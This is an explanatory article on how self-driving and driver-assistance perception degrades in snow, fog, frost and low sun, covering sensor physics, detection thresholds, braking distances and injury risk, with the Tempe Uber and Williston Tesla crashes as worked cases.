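# How AI Perception Fails in Snow, Frost and Other Unusual Physical Conditions

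## How a driving computer sees, and what counts as a failure

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software does some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. It needs a perception system, meaning the sensors and software that work out what is around a machine and where it is. Most perception systems use cameras. Many add lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar, which measures distance and speed with reflected radio waves. Delivery robots and drones use similar sensors and software.

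Falling snow, frost on a lens, fog, low sun and floodwater change what reaches the sensors. The software may then miss a person, detect one who is not there, or misjudge where a person is, and the vehicle may hit someone as a result. More people are being exposed to this risk. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, had driven 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

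### From light to brakes

Commercial companies publish little about how their systems work internally, so Autoware, an open-source driving system, is a convenient example. Autoware's *Perception component design* describes a chain of modules, each passing its results to the next.

Suppose that a pedestrian steps off a kerb ahead of the car. Light from her coat lands on a camera sensor, which turns it into a grid of pixels. A neural network, the detector, takes in the grid and returns a list of boxes. Each box has a class, such as "pedestrian" or "truck", and a confidence score, the number between 0 and 1 that a model attaches to a detection. (Whether boxes with a score of 0.6 turn out right six times in ten is a matter of calibration.)

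The software then discards every box whose score falls below a fixed threshold. In Autoware's *tensorrt_yolox*, a camera detector, the default threshold is 0.35. Without a threshold, the car would have to react to every low-scoring box around a shadow or a post.

The tracker then links the boxes from one moment to the next, gives each object an identity and estimates its velocity. By default, Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* produces output ten times a second and has a track lifetime of one second, so it does not immediately drop a pedestrian whom the detector loses for a few frames. A prediction module extends her path into the future. The planner compares that path with the car's own, finds that they cross, and chooses a trajectory that stops short of her. The controller turns the trajectory into brake pressure.

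Besides using the camera, Autoware groups lidar points into clusters without classifying them. It also gives the planner a set of points that the car must avoid or stop for, whatever they belong to. The car can therefore still stop for a pedestrian the camera detector misses, if she reflects enough laser light back to the sensor. But the module's designers want it to leave out water splashes, smoke and vapour, so it must distinguish these from real obstacles.

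### One threshold, two kinds of weather

In an example with a threshold of 0.5, the pedestrian scores 0.62 in clear air, so the software keeps her box. In snow, flakes break up her outline and lower its contrast with the road. Her score falls to 0.41, and the software deletes the box. The planner receives a list with no pedestrian in it, not even a possible one with a low score, so the road appears free based on the camera alone. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 14 metres for every second she goes undetected.

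The tracker helps if she scored above 0.5 a moment earlier, because her track then lasts for a second. If her score stays low for longer than that, the track expires. If she walks out from behind a parked van into thick snow, she may never have scored above 0.5, in which case there is no track to keep.

Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would let the system detect her again. But it would also count everything else that scores between 0.35 and 0.5 as a person, perhaps a snowbank or a postbox, and a car that brakes hard for a snowbank may be hit from behind. Snow lowers the scores of real people into the range of other objects, so no threshold separates the two as well as one did in clear air.

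### Models that merge the steps

Critics of this chain object that errors travel down it. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, argue that reasoning and control amplify the noise in perception. They survey an alternative, the vision-language-action model: a large model that takes in camera images and instructions and outputs movements or a driving path. They write it as

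a_t = H(F(x | θ))

Here x is the input at time t, which consists of images, an instruction in words, the car's own speed and often lidar points. F is a vision-language model with learned parameters θ. H, the "head", is a smaller component that turns F's internal representation into an action a_t. The action may be a list of points for the car to drive through, or a steering angle with a throttle and brake setting.

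This formula doesn't require a list of objects, so the system doesn't need a threshold that could exclude the pedestrian. The system can still miss her if snow makes her signal in the internal representation too weak to change the car's path. Engineers will then find it harder to tell where the failure happened.

Companies' driving systems differ less than their publicity suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Waymo, Tesla and the British company Wayve all train their systems end to end, using errors in the final output to adjust every part of the network. The systems differ in how many separate parts they have. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions and another, a vision-language model, that interprets rare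 scenes. A third component uses both to generate the car's path, and a separate layer checks the path before the car follows it. Because the first component produces a list of objects, engineers can compare the list with what was on the street and count the objects it missed.

### Kinds of failure

"The car failed to see her" can mean several different things, and they call for different repairs.

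| Failure | Meaning | Example in snow |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection (false negative) | An object is present and the system does not report it | The pedestrian scores 0.41 and her box disappears |
| False detection (false positive) | The system reports an object that is not present | A plume of blown snow becomes a "pedestrian" and the car brakes |
| Wrong class | The system reports the object under the wrong label | A person in a bulky coat becomes a "post", which the planner expects to stay put |
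| Wrong position | The system puts the object in the wrong place | The box sits on the pavement while the person is in the lane |
| Late detection | The report is right but comes too late to act on | The score first passes 0.5 when the car can no longer stop |
| Wrong decision | Perception is right and the planner chooses badly | The planner expects a correctly tracked person to wait |

A single crash can involve several of these failures. In March 2018, an SUV that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. Snow was not a factor, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, used the vehicle's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in unusual detail.

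Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classed her as a vehicle. When lidar detected her at 5.2 seconds, the software changed her class to "other", meaning unknown. It changed the class back to "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds, alternated between the two, and then changed it to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds. Each change discarded her tracking history, so the software repeatedly treated someone walking across the road as a stationary object. It did not predict that she would be squarely in the SUV's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

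By then, the car could avoid her only by braking harder than its designers allowed. The software held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it worried about false alarms. The human operator, whose job was to step in, had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

The car in Tempe had the woman in its data for more than five seconds, so strictly speaking it did not miss her. It misclassified her, which led it to predict the wrong path for her and register the danger late. A decision rule then used up most of the remaining time. The rule existed only because false detections were common enough to worry its designers, and it involved the same trade-off as choosing a threshold.

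### Broken parts, and parts that are not good enough

Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Car engineers have a separate category for hazards like this one, which arise even though every part works as its designers intended. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), numbered ISO 21448, covers these hazards, while the older ISO 26262 series covers malfunctions, such as a dead camera or a software fault.

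ISO (2022) calls the cause of such hazards a "functional insufficiency" and describes two kinds. In the first, the designers left something out of the specification. Uber's design fits this description well, because it made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. In the second, the technology has a limit, such as the range of a sensor or the accuracy of a classifier. An insufficiency does harm only when some circumstance, the "triggering condition", activates it. ISO's example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. For the pedestrian who scores 0.41, snowfall is the triggering condition and the detector's weakness in snow is the insufficiency.

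The distinction between a fault and an insufficiency is not perfectly sharp. ISO concedes that one could read an insufficiency as a kind of design fault, and a camera behind a layer of frost is undamaged but useless. The distinction still matters in practice because a self-test that looks only for electrical faults will pass the frosted camera.

### Distribution shift and average precision

A neural network learns from examples and is reliable on images that resemble them, so a detector that works in sunshine may do worse in snow. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it is used in. Driving datasets consist mostly of clear daytime scenes, so a snowy street is a shift for many detectors.

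Measuring the damage takes some definitions. Testers run the detector on images in which people have already drawn the correct boxes. A detection usually counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps a drawn box enough, commonly when the area the two boxes share is at least half of the total area they cover. Then

precision = correct detections / all detections

recall = correct detections / all objects really present

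Suppose a scene contains ten pedestrians. If a detector with a threshold of 0.5 returns eight boxes and six are correct, its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.6. With the threshold lowered to 0.3, it might return sixteen boxes with eight correct, which raises recall to 0.8 and lowers precision to 0.5. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) explains that varying the threshold traces a curve of precision against recall. The area under the curve is the average precision, the usual score for detectors. Its mean over all classes (cars, buses, people and so on) is the mean average precision.

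Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, used these measures to test five detectors. They trained each one on 12,424 clear daytime images, then ran it on fog, rain, snow and night scenes without further training. YOLO11m did best in clear conditions, with a mean average precision of 0.68, but its score fell to 0.52 in snow and 0.32 at night. The drop in snow varied by object type. The score for cars did not fall, while the score for buses fell from 0.62 to 0.26, though the snow images contained only 68 buses.

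In snow, YOLO11m's recall for people fell from 0.55 to 0.47, meaning it missed 53 of every 100 people instead of 45. Its precision rose from 0.75 to 0.81, so a larger share of its detections were correct. Both changes would be expected if snow lowers the scores the model gives to real people until some fall below the threshold.

The bad-weather images came from a different collection, so weather was not the only thing that changed. YOLO11m scored slightly higher in fog than in clear air, and fog is unlikely to have helped. A recall of 0.55 also doesn't mean that a car overlooks almost half the people in front of it, because a car gets many frames of the same person and often has other sensors. Average precision gives a distant pedestrian on the pavement the same weight as someone ten metres ahead in the lane, and it combines results across all confidence thresholds, while a car has to use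 one.

### Who is driving

The consequences of a missed detection depend on whether a person is also watching the road. The industry describes this with six levels of driving automation, which the engineering body SAE International first published in 2014. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a one-page chart of the levels, places the main division between levels 2 and 3.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of automation. At level 0 the car gives only warnings and momentary help, such as automatic emergency braking. At level 1 it helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 with both together. At all three levels a person is driving, even with their feet off the pedals, and must supervise constantly. From level 3 upwards the system performs the complete driving task. At level 3 a person must still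 take over when the car signals. At level 4, which includes local driverless taxis, nobody has to take over, but the system works only within its operational design domain, the stated conditions for which its makers designed it. A level 5 system would work everywhere and in all conditions.

Driver assistance means levels 0 to 2, in which a person must supervise and take over when needed. Driverless operation means that no person in the vehicle is responsible for driving, as at levels 4 and 5.

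A person using driver assistance may brake for a pedestrian the software has lost track of, but only if they know that help is needed. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, the US road safety regulator NHTSA asked about nine crashes in reduced visibility, such as glare, fog and dust, with Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" driver assistance switched on. NHTSA wrote that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system. A driverless taxi has no driver to step in, so the vehicle itself has to detect that it can no longer see well enough and reach a safe state, for example by pulling over.

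Developers and regulators have four main answers, and most companies mix them. The first is to train on more snow data, real or simulated, and to use larger models that cope better with unfamiliar conditions. Wayve argues that a single large network adapts more easily to new conditions. The second is to use more kinds of sensor, in the hope that lidar or radar will detect what a camera misses. Waymo does this, and its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that better AI is not enough by itself. The third is to limit operation, as Uber did when it ruled out testing in heavy rain and snow. The fourth is to judge the whole vehicle by its crash rate, regardless of how its detector scores on a test set. Waymo reports a more than ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers.

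## What snow, frost, fog and glare do to cameras, lidar and radar

Cameras, lidar and radar all detect electromagnetic waves, and weather affects them differently mainly because their wavelengths differ. The wavelength is about 0.0005 millimetres for visible light, 0.0009 millimetres for the infrared light used by most car lidars, and 4 millimetres for car radar. A typical fog droplet is about 0.01 millimetres across, more than ten times the lidar wavelength but hundreds of times smaller than the radar wavelength. Fog therefore scatters light strongly but barely affects radar. Snow or ice stuck to a sensor can stop any of the three from working.

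### Cameras in fog

Engineers describe a camera image in fog with the haze equation:

I = J t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−b d)

I is the brightness the camera records at a pixel, and J is the brightness the object there would have in clear air. The transmission, t, is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera without scattering. The airlight, A, is the brightness of the fog itself. The distance to the object in metres is d, and the extinction coefficient, b, is how much light the fog removes per metre. The term J t is the object's own light, which fades with distance, and A(1 − t) is the light from elsewhere that droplets scatter into the lens, which increases with distance.

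Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5% of its original value, so b is about 3 divided by the visibility. At a visibility of 100 metres, b is about 0.03 per metre. For a pedestrian 50 metres away, t = exp(−1.5), or about 0.22, so the contrast between her and whatever is right behind her falls to about 22% of its original value.

Suppose her coat has a brightness of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the wall behind her 0.7 and the fog 0.8. In clear air, coat and wall differ by 0.5. Through 50 metres of fog, the camera records 0.67 for the coat and 0.78 for the wall, a difference of 0.11. Software can restore the contrast, but this also amplifies the sensor's noise, by a factor of about 4.5 at 50 metres and 20 at 100 metres.

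The equation assumes that the fog is uniform. At night, much of the airlight comes from the car's own headlights, which is why full beam makes fog harder to see through.

### Falling snow and low sun

The haze equation works less well for snow, because individual flakes near the lens can block part of the view. A flake 5 millimetres across and half a metre from the lens hides as much as a half-metre-wide object at 50 metres, enough to cover the upper body of a pedestrian at that distance. *Event-Based De-Snowing for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists the size and density of the flakes, the ambient light and the camera's exposure settings among the factors that affect how snowfall looks in an image. A car at 50 km/h moves 14 centimetres during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, so nearby flakes appear as streaks. A single flake rarely spoils more than a frame or two, and a tracker can follow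 an object through that gap, but thick snow spoils many frames in a row.

In *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather*, Neumeister and Pape (2019) tested five production cars for the US Federal Highway Administration on a closed track in Ohio. Their team drove the cars, labelled A to E, through artificial and natural bad weather in March 2018 and January 2019. All five had level 2 driver assistance and used cameras, and four also had radar.

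A snow gun beside the track blew a cloud of snow thick enough to hide the car ahead for a moment, but neither of the two cars tested lost track of it. The cloud was narrow, so this was a mild test. Artificial rain along 300 metres of track caused more problems. All three cars in that test intermittently lost track of the car ahead, and car B braked hard on every run as it approached the sprinklers, as if they were a stopped object.

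Low sun also degrades camera images by saturating pixels. Each pixel collects charge in proportion to the light it receives, up to a maximum. Direct sunlight drives the pixels in part of the image to that maximum, so they all record the same value and the detail there is lost. A shorter exposure recovers this detail but leaves the shadows so dark that their own detail is lost in sensor noise. Sunlight scattered inside the lens or by a dirty windscreen also adds light to the rest of the image, which lowers contrast much as airlight does.

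Neumeister and Pape's team drove the cars round a curve that pointed them at the sun when it was less than 15 degrees above the horizon. Cars A and B had already lost the lane on this curve without glare, so their runs don't show whether glare had an effect. Car C held the lane in all three of its runs and car E in all seven. Car D issued takeover requests in two of seven runs, both times near the strongest glare. The report's summary puts takeover requests in the January tests at about half of runs, but its run-by-run results show two in fourteen. The Federal Highway Administration's *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather*, which summarizes later tests at the same site, also describes glare on a wet road hiding the lane lines at night.

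### Snow on the road

Snow on the ground leaves the camera's image sharp but hides features the software relies on, such as lane markings. *SnowyLane* (2025), a dataset for finding lanes on snowy rural roads, sorts snow cover into three levels. In light cover the markings are still visible, in medium cover traffic has left tyre tracks, and in heavy cover both the markings and the asphalt disappear.

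In Neumeister and Pape's tests, a driver let each car drift gently towards the lane line and then released the wheel. On dry, bare road, Car D never indicated that it had found the lane lines. When the team hid the markings under a continuous strip of snow, Car D indicated lane lines in four of seven runs, probably because the edge of the snow stood out better against the asphalt than the paint did. With patchy snow, it did so in one of nine runs. Car E found the lines in six of seven runs with each type of snow cover. Car D still left its lane in all seven runs with continuous snow, including the four in which it indicated lane lines.

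A car that mistakes the edge of the snow for a lane line will steer off course where the two diverge. The Federal Highway Administration reports that in the winter of 2021, a camera-based production car followed a ridge of piled-up snow into the adjacent lane. A second car, which located itself by matching lidar readings to a detailed map, lost its position and calculated that it was far from its planned path. Snowbanks can cause this error because they change the shapes that such a system compares with its map.

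### Lidar in fog

A lidar calculates distance from the delay of the echo:

d = c τ / 2

where c is the speed of light, τ is the time between pulse and echo, and the 2 accounts for the trip out and back. An object 50 metres away returns its echo after about 333 nanoseconds, and an error of one nanosecond shifts it by 15 centimetres. Temperature alone can cause an error of this kind. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), a survey, cites a test in which going from −20°C to +60°C lengthened the delay by about 6.8 nanoseconds, or roughly a metre.

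In fog, a lidar pulse has to pass through the droplets twice, so if a fraction t survives one way, t² survives the round trip. When visibility is 100 metres, a pulse that travels to a pedestrian 50 metres away and back keeps exp(−3), or about 5%, of the energy it would keep in clear air. The droplets also reflect light back to the sensor, and because echoes weaken steeply with distance, droplets a few metres away can return more light than a car much further off.

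Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, tested four Velodyne and Ibeo lidars in a fog chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, France. They moved half-metre-square panels along the chamber to find how far away each sensor could detect them. When visibility was below 40 metres, the sensors could detect a panel only within 25 metres, even if it reflected 90% of the light. In clear air, the Velodyne sensors have a range of 120 metres for objects that reflect 80%.

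The result fits the equation. At 40 metres' visibility b is 0.075, and a pulse that travels 25 metres and back keeps about 2% of its energy. The true limits are probably worse, because the panels always faced the sensor and their wet surfaces strengthened the echo. Recording the last echo of each pulse helped, since it is more likely to come from a solid object, but this and other adjustments gained only a few metres in all. The hardware is old, but newer lidars still have to keep their laser power safe for people's eyes, which limits how far they can make up for the loss.

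Li, Duthon and colleagues (2020) used the same facility to train a model that predicts the lowest visibility at which a lidar can still measure a distance (*What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?*). A carmaker could use this prediction when specifying a sensor.

### Lidar in snow

Snowflakes are large enough to return clear echoes, so snowfall adds points to the lidar data that don't belong to any solid object. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) estimate that snow made up 9% of the points on average, and 28% in the worst frame, in WADS-3D, a dataset they built from drives in northern Michigan. The average was 7% in CADC, a Canadian dataset. A car ahead makes matters worse by whirling up loose snow. In tests in Finland and Sweden described in the 2021 survey, this left empty patches in the lidar data in front of and behind the test car.

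Yang and Bos tested five lidar detectors, all trained on clear-weather data, on WADS-3D and found that average precision for cars rose with heavier snowfall, although one would expect it to fall. The same happened on CADC after they adapted the detectors to its different sensor.

To find out why, they removed the airborne snow from the WADS-3D data with a filter. Average precision improved by a mean of 6.7%, so the flakes had been hurting detection, but the upward trend remained. Cars in heavier snowfall had more lidar points on them, even though they were not significantly closer. Yang and Bos think snow lying on the cars is responsible. It makes a car bulkier and scatters laser light in all directions, whereas glossy paint can reflect a slanting pulse away from the sensor like a mirror. *All Weather Perception* (2016) had also reported stronger lidar returns from snow-covered objects.

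This result is encouraging mainly for parked cars. Yang and Bos had too few other objects to test, and they leave open whether pedestrians benefit. A person walking through snow collects far less of it than a car parked in it overnight.

### Filtering out the snow

Engineers often try to delete the false points before they reach the detector. A well-known method, Dynamic Radius Outlier Removal (DROR), works because points on a solid surface have close neighbours, while a snowflake is usually isolated. *LiSnowNet* (2022) explains that the filter sorts all points into a search tree, then counts the neighbours inside a sphere around each point. If there are too few, it labels the point as snow. The sphere's radius grows with distance from the sensor because the laser beams fan out, leaving points on a distant surface further apart.

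The method works poorly on small, distant objects. The lidar behind WADS-3D takes a reading about every 0.17 degrees horizontally and every 0.5 degrees vertically. At 100 metres, its readings are about 30 centimetres apart horizontally and 90 centimetres apart vertically, so a standing adult returns about three points. Each of these points has at most two neighbours on the person, so a filter that requires three will delete the whole person unless the ground or something else nearby adds a few points. *CNN-based Lidar Point Cloud De-Noising in Adverse Weather* (2019) criticises DROR and related filters for discarding isolated echoes from real objects and so shortening the sensor's range, which matters most at high speed.

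Some other filters delete weak echoes, on the assumption that snow reflects less than solid objects, but they can also delete points from a dark coat, which reflects little infrared light. Others keep any dense cluster of points, and *DSOR* (2021) warns that in heavy snow such a filter will treat the snow itself as an object. Filters can also be too slow. *LiSnowNet* reports that a moderate lidar produces about 100,000 points ten times a second, too many for DROR to search in real time.

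The gains from filtering are also often modest. On CADC, filtering barely improved detection for Yang and Bos, which suggests that detectors can learn to ignore thin snow without it. ROADVIEW, a European research project on automated driving in bad weather (2022–2026), developed a faster filter based on a neural network. According to CCAM's *ROADVIEW Advances Automated Driving in Rain, Fog and Snow* (2026), the filter improved object detection by up to 2% and the labelling of individual points by about 5%.

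### Radar and thermal cameras

Car radar generally works at 77 gigahertz, a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres. Particles much smaller than the wavelength scatter very little of the signal, so fog hardly weakens it. Dry snowflakes are larger but consist mostly of air, and ice absorbs little energy at this frequency. Liquid water absorbs a great deal, so wet snow in the air weakens the signal more than dry snow does. A layer of wet snow on the radar's cover weakens it even more, because the signal crosses the layer on the way out and again on the way back.

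The long waves that help radar through fog also limit its detail. An antenna's narrowest possible beam has a width, in radians, of roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. For an antenna 10 centimetres wide, that is 0.039 radians, or 2.2 degrees, which makes the beam about 2 metres across at 50 metres. A person standing beside a parked car can therefore merge with it into a single radar echo. The lidar used for WADS-3D takes a reading every 15 centimetres at the same distance.

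Radar measures speed directly from the change in frequency of the echo, so a walking person may stand out from a stationary car. It can detect that something is 50 metres away and approaching at walking pace, but it often cannot identify the object, and it cannot detect lane markings.

Thermal cameras record the heat that objects give off, so they work in the dark and are less affected by low sun. In Michigan Tech's *Driving in the Snow is a Team Effort for AI Sensors*, Jeremy Bos recalls a deer in data from snowy roads. The lidar software gave a 30% chance of an obstacle and the camera software 50%, while the infrared software gave a 90% chance of a deer. This is a single example, and scores from different models are not directly comparable. Dense fog also blocks thermal cameras, because its droplets are about as wide as the wavelengths they detect. Ordinary glass blocks those wavelengths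 too, so the cameras cannot be mounted behind the windscreen.

### Snow and ice on the sensor

A sensor that copes with snow in the air can still fail when snow covers it, and this can happen fast. *Are We Ready for Snow-tonomous Driving?*, a talk by ROADVIEW's coordinator, Aksoy, shows two moments 8.5 seconds apart on a drive through wet, sticky snow. A car at 50 km/h covers about 120 metres in that time. The lidar data and the front camera's picture deteriorated noticeably between the two moments. The radar also lost performance, but more gradually.

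Aksoy's example is a single drive, and other teams had more time to collect data. *RADIATE* (2020), a radar dataset, reports that heavy snowfall could block sensors within three minutes. *K-Radar* (2022), another radar dataset, reports that a lot of snow had built up on the front of the lidar after five minutes of driving in heavy snow. Sleet froze onto the lidar as a layer of frost, while light snow left little or no buildup.

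*Effect of Snow on Automotive LiDAR Perception Under Controlled Climatic Chamber Conditions* (2026) describes an experiment meant to separate the causes of lidar's visibility loss in snow. Researchers at Ontario Tech University in Canada put a 905-nanometre car lidar behind a clear plastic plate, aimed a snow gun at it for ten minutes at a time and recorded how much of a target the lidar could still detect. Doubling the snow gun's flow made visibility fall about 38% faster. Tilting the plate like a windscreen also sped up the loss, most of all at 40 degrees, the steepest tilt tested.

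Their comparison of wet and dry snow is harder to interpret. Of the snow that reached the plate, 88 to 96% of the wet snow, made at about −5°C, stayed on, against 70 to 82% of the dry snow, made at −15°C. But the lidar lost its target sooner in dry snow, which the researchers attributed to its larger, looser particles. The chamber had almost no wind, whereas the airflow on a moving car may carry dry snow away and leave wet snow in place, so the result does not contradict what Aksoy's team saw on the road.

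Neumeister and Pape tested ice by chilling cars to −9°C, spraying water over the sensors and leaving the cars in the cold for another six hours. With about 6 millimetres of ice on the sensors, every car's driver assistance refused to switch on. The team scraped the ice off layer by layer, and even thin layers kept the systems off. They then cleared one sensor completely and left some ice on the other:

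- Car A, with a clear camera and thin ice on its radar, followed another car in slow traffic. Its smallest gap averaged about 2.7 metres, compared with 5.2 metres in dry conditions.
- Car C, with a clear radar and a thin sheet of ice left in front of its camera, let the gap shrink to about 1.3 metres, compared with 4.3 metres.
- Car B, which relied on fewer sensors, could not complete a run with any ice on them.

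These figures are averages of only two or three runs, but the partly iced cars were more dangerous than the fully iced ones because their systems stayed on and performed worse. Packed snow caused a similar problem in car E. With a moderate amount over its camera and radar, the car stopped steering but still followed the car ahead properly. With more snow, it once lurched towards that car and the driver had to intervene.

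Radar tolerates bad weather only if its cover is reasonably clean. *All Weather Perception* found that radar worked with water on its surface, but packed snow and ice from motorway driving could disable it. On one of Neumeister and Pape's cars, slush on part of a heated radar disrupted the adaptive cruise control. Cameras are more easily impaired. With a wet lens, the detector in *All Weather Perception* could no longer recognise pedestrians or cars, though the lidar could still work with a wet cover. Heaters and wipers help, but they have to clear snow as fast as it builds up.

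| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Thermal camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog (100 m visibility, object at 50 m) | Keeps about 22% of contrast | Keeps about 5% of pulse energy; false points near the sensor | Little effect | May help in thin fog, not in dense fog |
| Falling snow | Flakes hide or streak parts of the image | False points, 7 to 9% of the total on average in two datasets | Little effect from dry snow, more from wet | Flakes hide parts of the image |
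| Frost, ice or packed snow on the sensor | Blurred or blocked; even a wet lens can defeat the detector | Tolerates some water; snow and ice block it | Tolerates some water; slush weakens it, and packed snow or ice can disable it | Blocked |
| Low sun | Saturated pixels and a veil over the image | Some added noise | No effect | Little effect |
| Snow on the road and on objects | Hides lane markings; snow edges can pass for lane lines | Landmarks no longer match the map; parked cars may be easier to detect | Little effect, but cannot read markings in any weather | Hides lane markings |

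## How a perception failure becomes an injury

A car that detects a pedestrian late has less room to brake, so it hits her at a higher speed and injures her more badly. Snow can delay the detection, and it also lengthens the distance the car needs to stop.

### Braking distance and impact speed

A car that brakes as hard as its tyres allow stops in a distance of

d = v² / (2 μ g)

where v is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and μ is the friction coefficient, the braking force the tyres can produce as a fraction of the car's weight. Reasonable round values are 0.75 for dry asphalt and 0.25 for packed snow, though both vary with the tyres and the surface. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the car needs about 27 metres to stop on the dry road and about 82 metres on the snow.

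If only a distance s is left when the brakes take hold, the car reaches the pedestrian at a speed of

v_impact = √(v² − 2 μ g s)

With 50 metres left on packed snow, the car hits her at √(400 − 245), or about 12.4 metres per second (45 km/h). On the dry road, it would have stopped 23 metres short of her.

Braking reduces the square of the car's speed by the same amount every metre, so the car loses most of its speed near the end. In the first 50 of those 82 metres, it loses only 38%. A small delay can therefore raise the impact speed considerably. If the detector finds the pedestrian one second later, the car travels another 20 metres before braking. If that leaves 50 metres for braking on snow instead of 70, the impact speed rises from 27 to 45 km/h. Swerving is not an easy alternative, because steering and braking share the same limited grip.

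### Impact speed and the risk of death

*A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2025) estimates how a pedestrian's risk of injury depends on impact speed and the height of the vehicle's front end. Monfort and Mueller work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. AutoConnectedCar (2024) reports their main figures. A pedestrian hit at 20 mph (32 km/h) has a 46% chance of at least a moderate injury, such as a broken bone or concussion, and a 1% chance of dying. At 35 mph (56 km/h), these chances rise to 86% and 19%. Above 50 mph (80 km/h), more than 80% of pedestrians die.

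The 45 km/h impact falls between the first two speeds, and an S-shaped (logistic) curve drawn through the death risks at those speeds gives a risk of about 5% at 45 km/h. The same curve gives about 84% at 80 km/h, which agrees with the third figure. The table uses this curve for a car that starts at 72 km/h.

| Distance left when braking starts | Impact speed, dry road | Impact speed, packed snow | Approximate risk of death on snow |
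|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | Stops in time | 10 km/h | Under 1% |
| 70 m | Stops in time | 27 km/h | Under 1% |
| 50 m | Stops in time | 45 km/h | 5% |
| 30 m | Stops in time | 57 km/h | 21% |
| 10 m | 57 km/h | 67 km/h | 50% |

A pedestrian's risk of serious injury depends on the vehicle's speed and type. According to IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians*, the risk from a car of median height rises from 9% at 15 mph to 52% at 35 mph, and the risk from a median-height pickup truck rises more steeply. These percentages are rough because Monfort and Mueller had data on only 202 crashes.

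Snow also limits how far ahead the car can detect people. To stop in time for anything it detects, a car must go no faster than √(2 μ g r), where r is its detection range. With a range of 50 metres, the limit is 98 km/h on a dry road and 56 km/h on packed snow. If falling snow also halves the range to 25 metres, the limit on packed snow drops to 40 km/h. These limits assume that the brakes act at the instant of detection, so the true limits are lower.

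### Williston, 2016: a truck the car never detected

US regulators are investigating Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust, but the crashes that investigators have documented most fully did not involve bad weather. They still show how a perception failure leads to an injury and what else has to go wrong for that to happen.

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph (119 km/h) on a divided highway near Williston, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on. The day was clear and the road was dry. A truck coming the other way turned left across the highway. The car's roof struck the trailer as the car passed under it, and the driver died.

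The NTSB found no record that the car had detected the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. The car gave no collision warning and did not brake. Its emergency braking system checked for vehicles ahead in the same lane. It could also brake for an object it couldn't classify, but only if both the camera and the radar detected it. NHTSA later tested the Tesla and a comparable Mercedes on a track, and neither responded effectively to crossing vehicles. NHTSA concluded that the Tesla system had no defect, because carmakers had not designed such systems to brake for crossing traffic. In ISO's terms, the failure to brake came from a gap in the specification rather than a malfunction.

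The NTSB calculated that the drivers had about 10.4 seconds to respond, enough for either to prevent the crash. A car travelling at 74 mph needs about 74 metres to stop on a dry road, a distance it covers at that speed in just over two seconds. But the Tesla's driver never braked or steered. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds during that time.

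The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention. It also blamed Tesla's design. ISHN's *Driver errors, overreliance on automation, led to fatal Tesla crash* reports that the design let the car driver stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to highways with entry and exit ramps, but the software let him switch it on elsewhere.

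### Tempe, 2018: detection without braking

The Uber test vehicle that killed a woman in Tempe detected her, but it kept reclassifying her and discarding her tracking history. The speeds the NTSB lists allow a rough estimate of how much difference this made.

When the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the SUV was about 50 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which it could increase to 5 m/s² per second. Even within these limits, the SUV could have stopped in about 42 metres. It didn't brake because the software first predicted that the "bicycle" would stay where it was, and then that it would travel along the next lane.

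When the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, the SUV was about 22 metres from her. Police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, so a full stop would have taken about 21 metres, not counting the distance travelled while the brakes built up pressure. The SUV could no longer realistically avoid her, but it could have hit her more slowly. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed from about 63 km/h to about 28 km/h, which on the curve above lowers the risk of death from roughly a third to less than 1%. With Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, the impact speed would still have been about 56 km/h.

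After the one-second hold on braking, Uber's system could brake hard only if doing so would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Volvo had fitted the SUV with its own system for avoiding pedestrians, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was being tested. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the system reclassifies it, and to brake hard even when that can only make a collision less severe.

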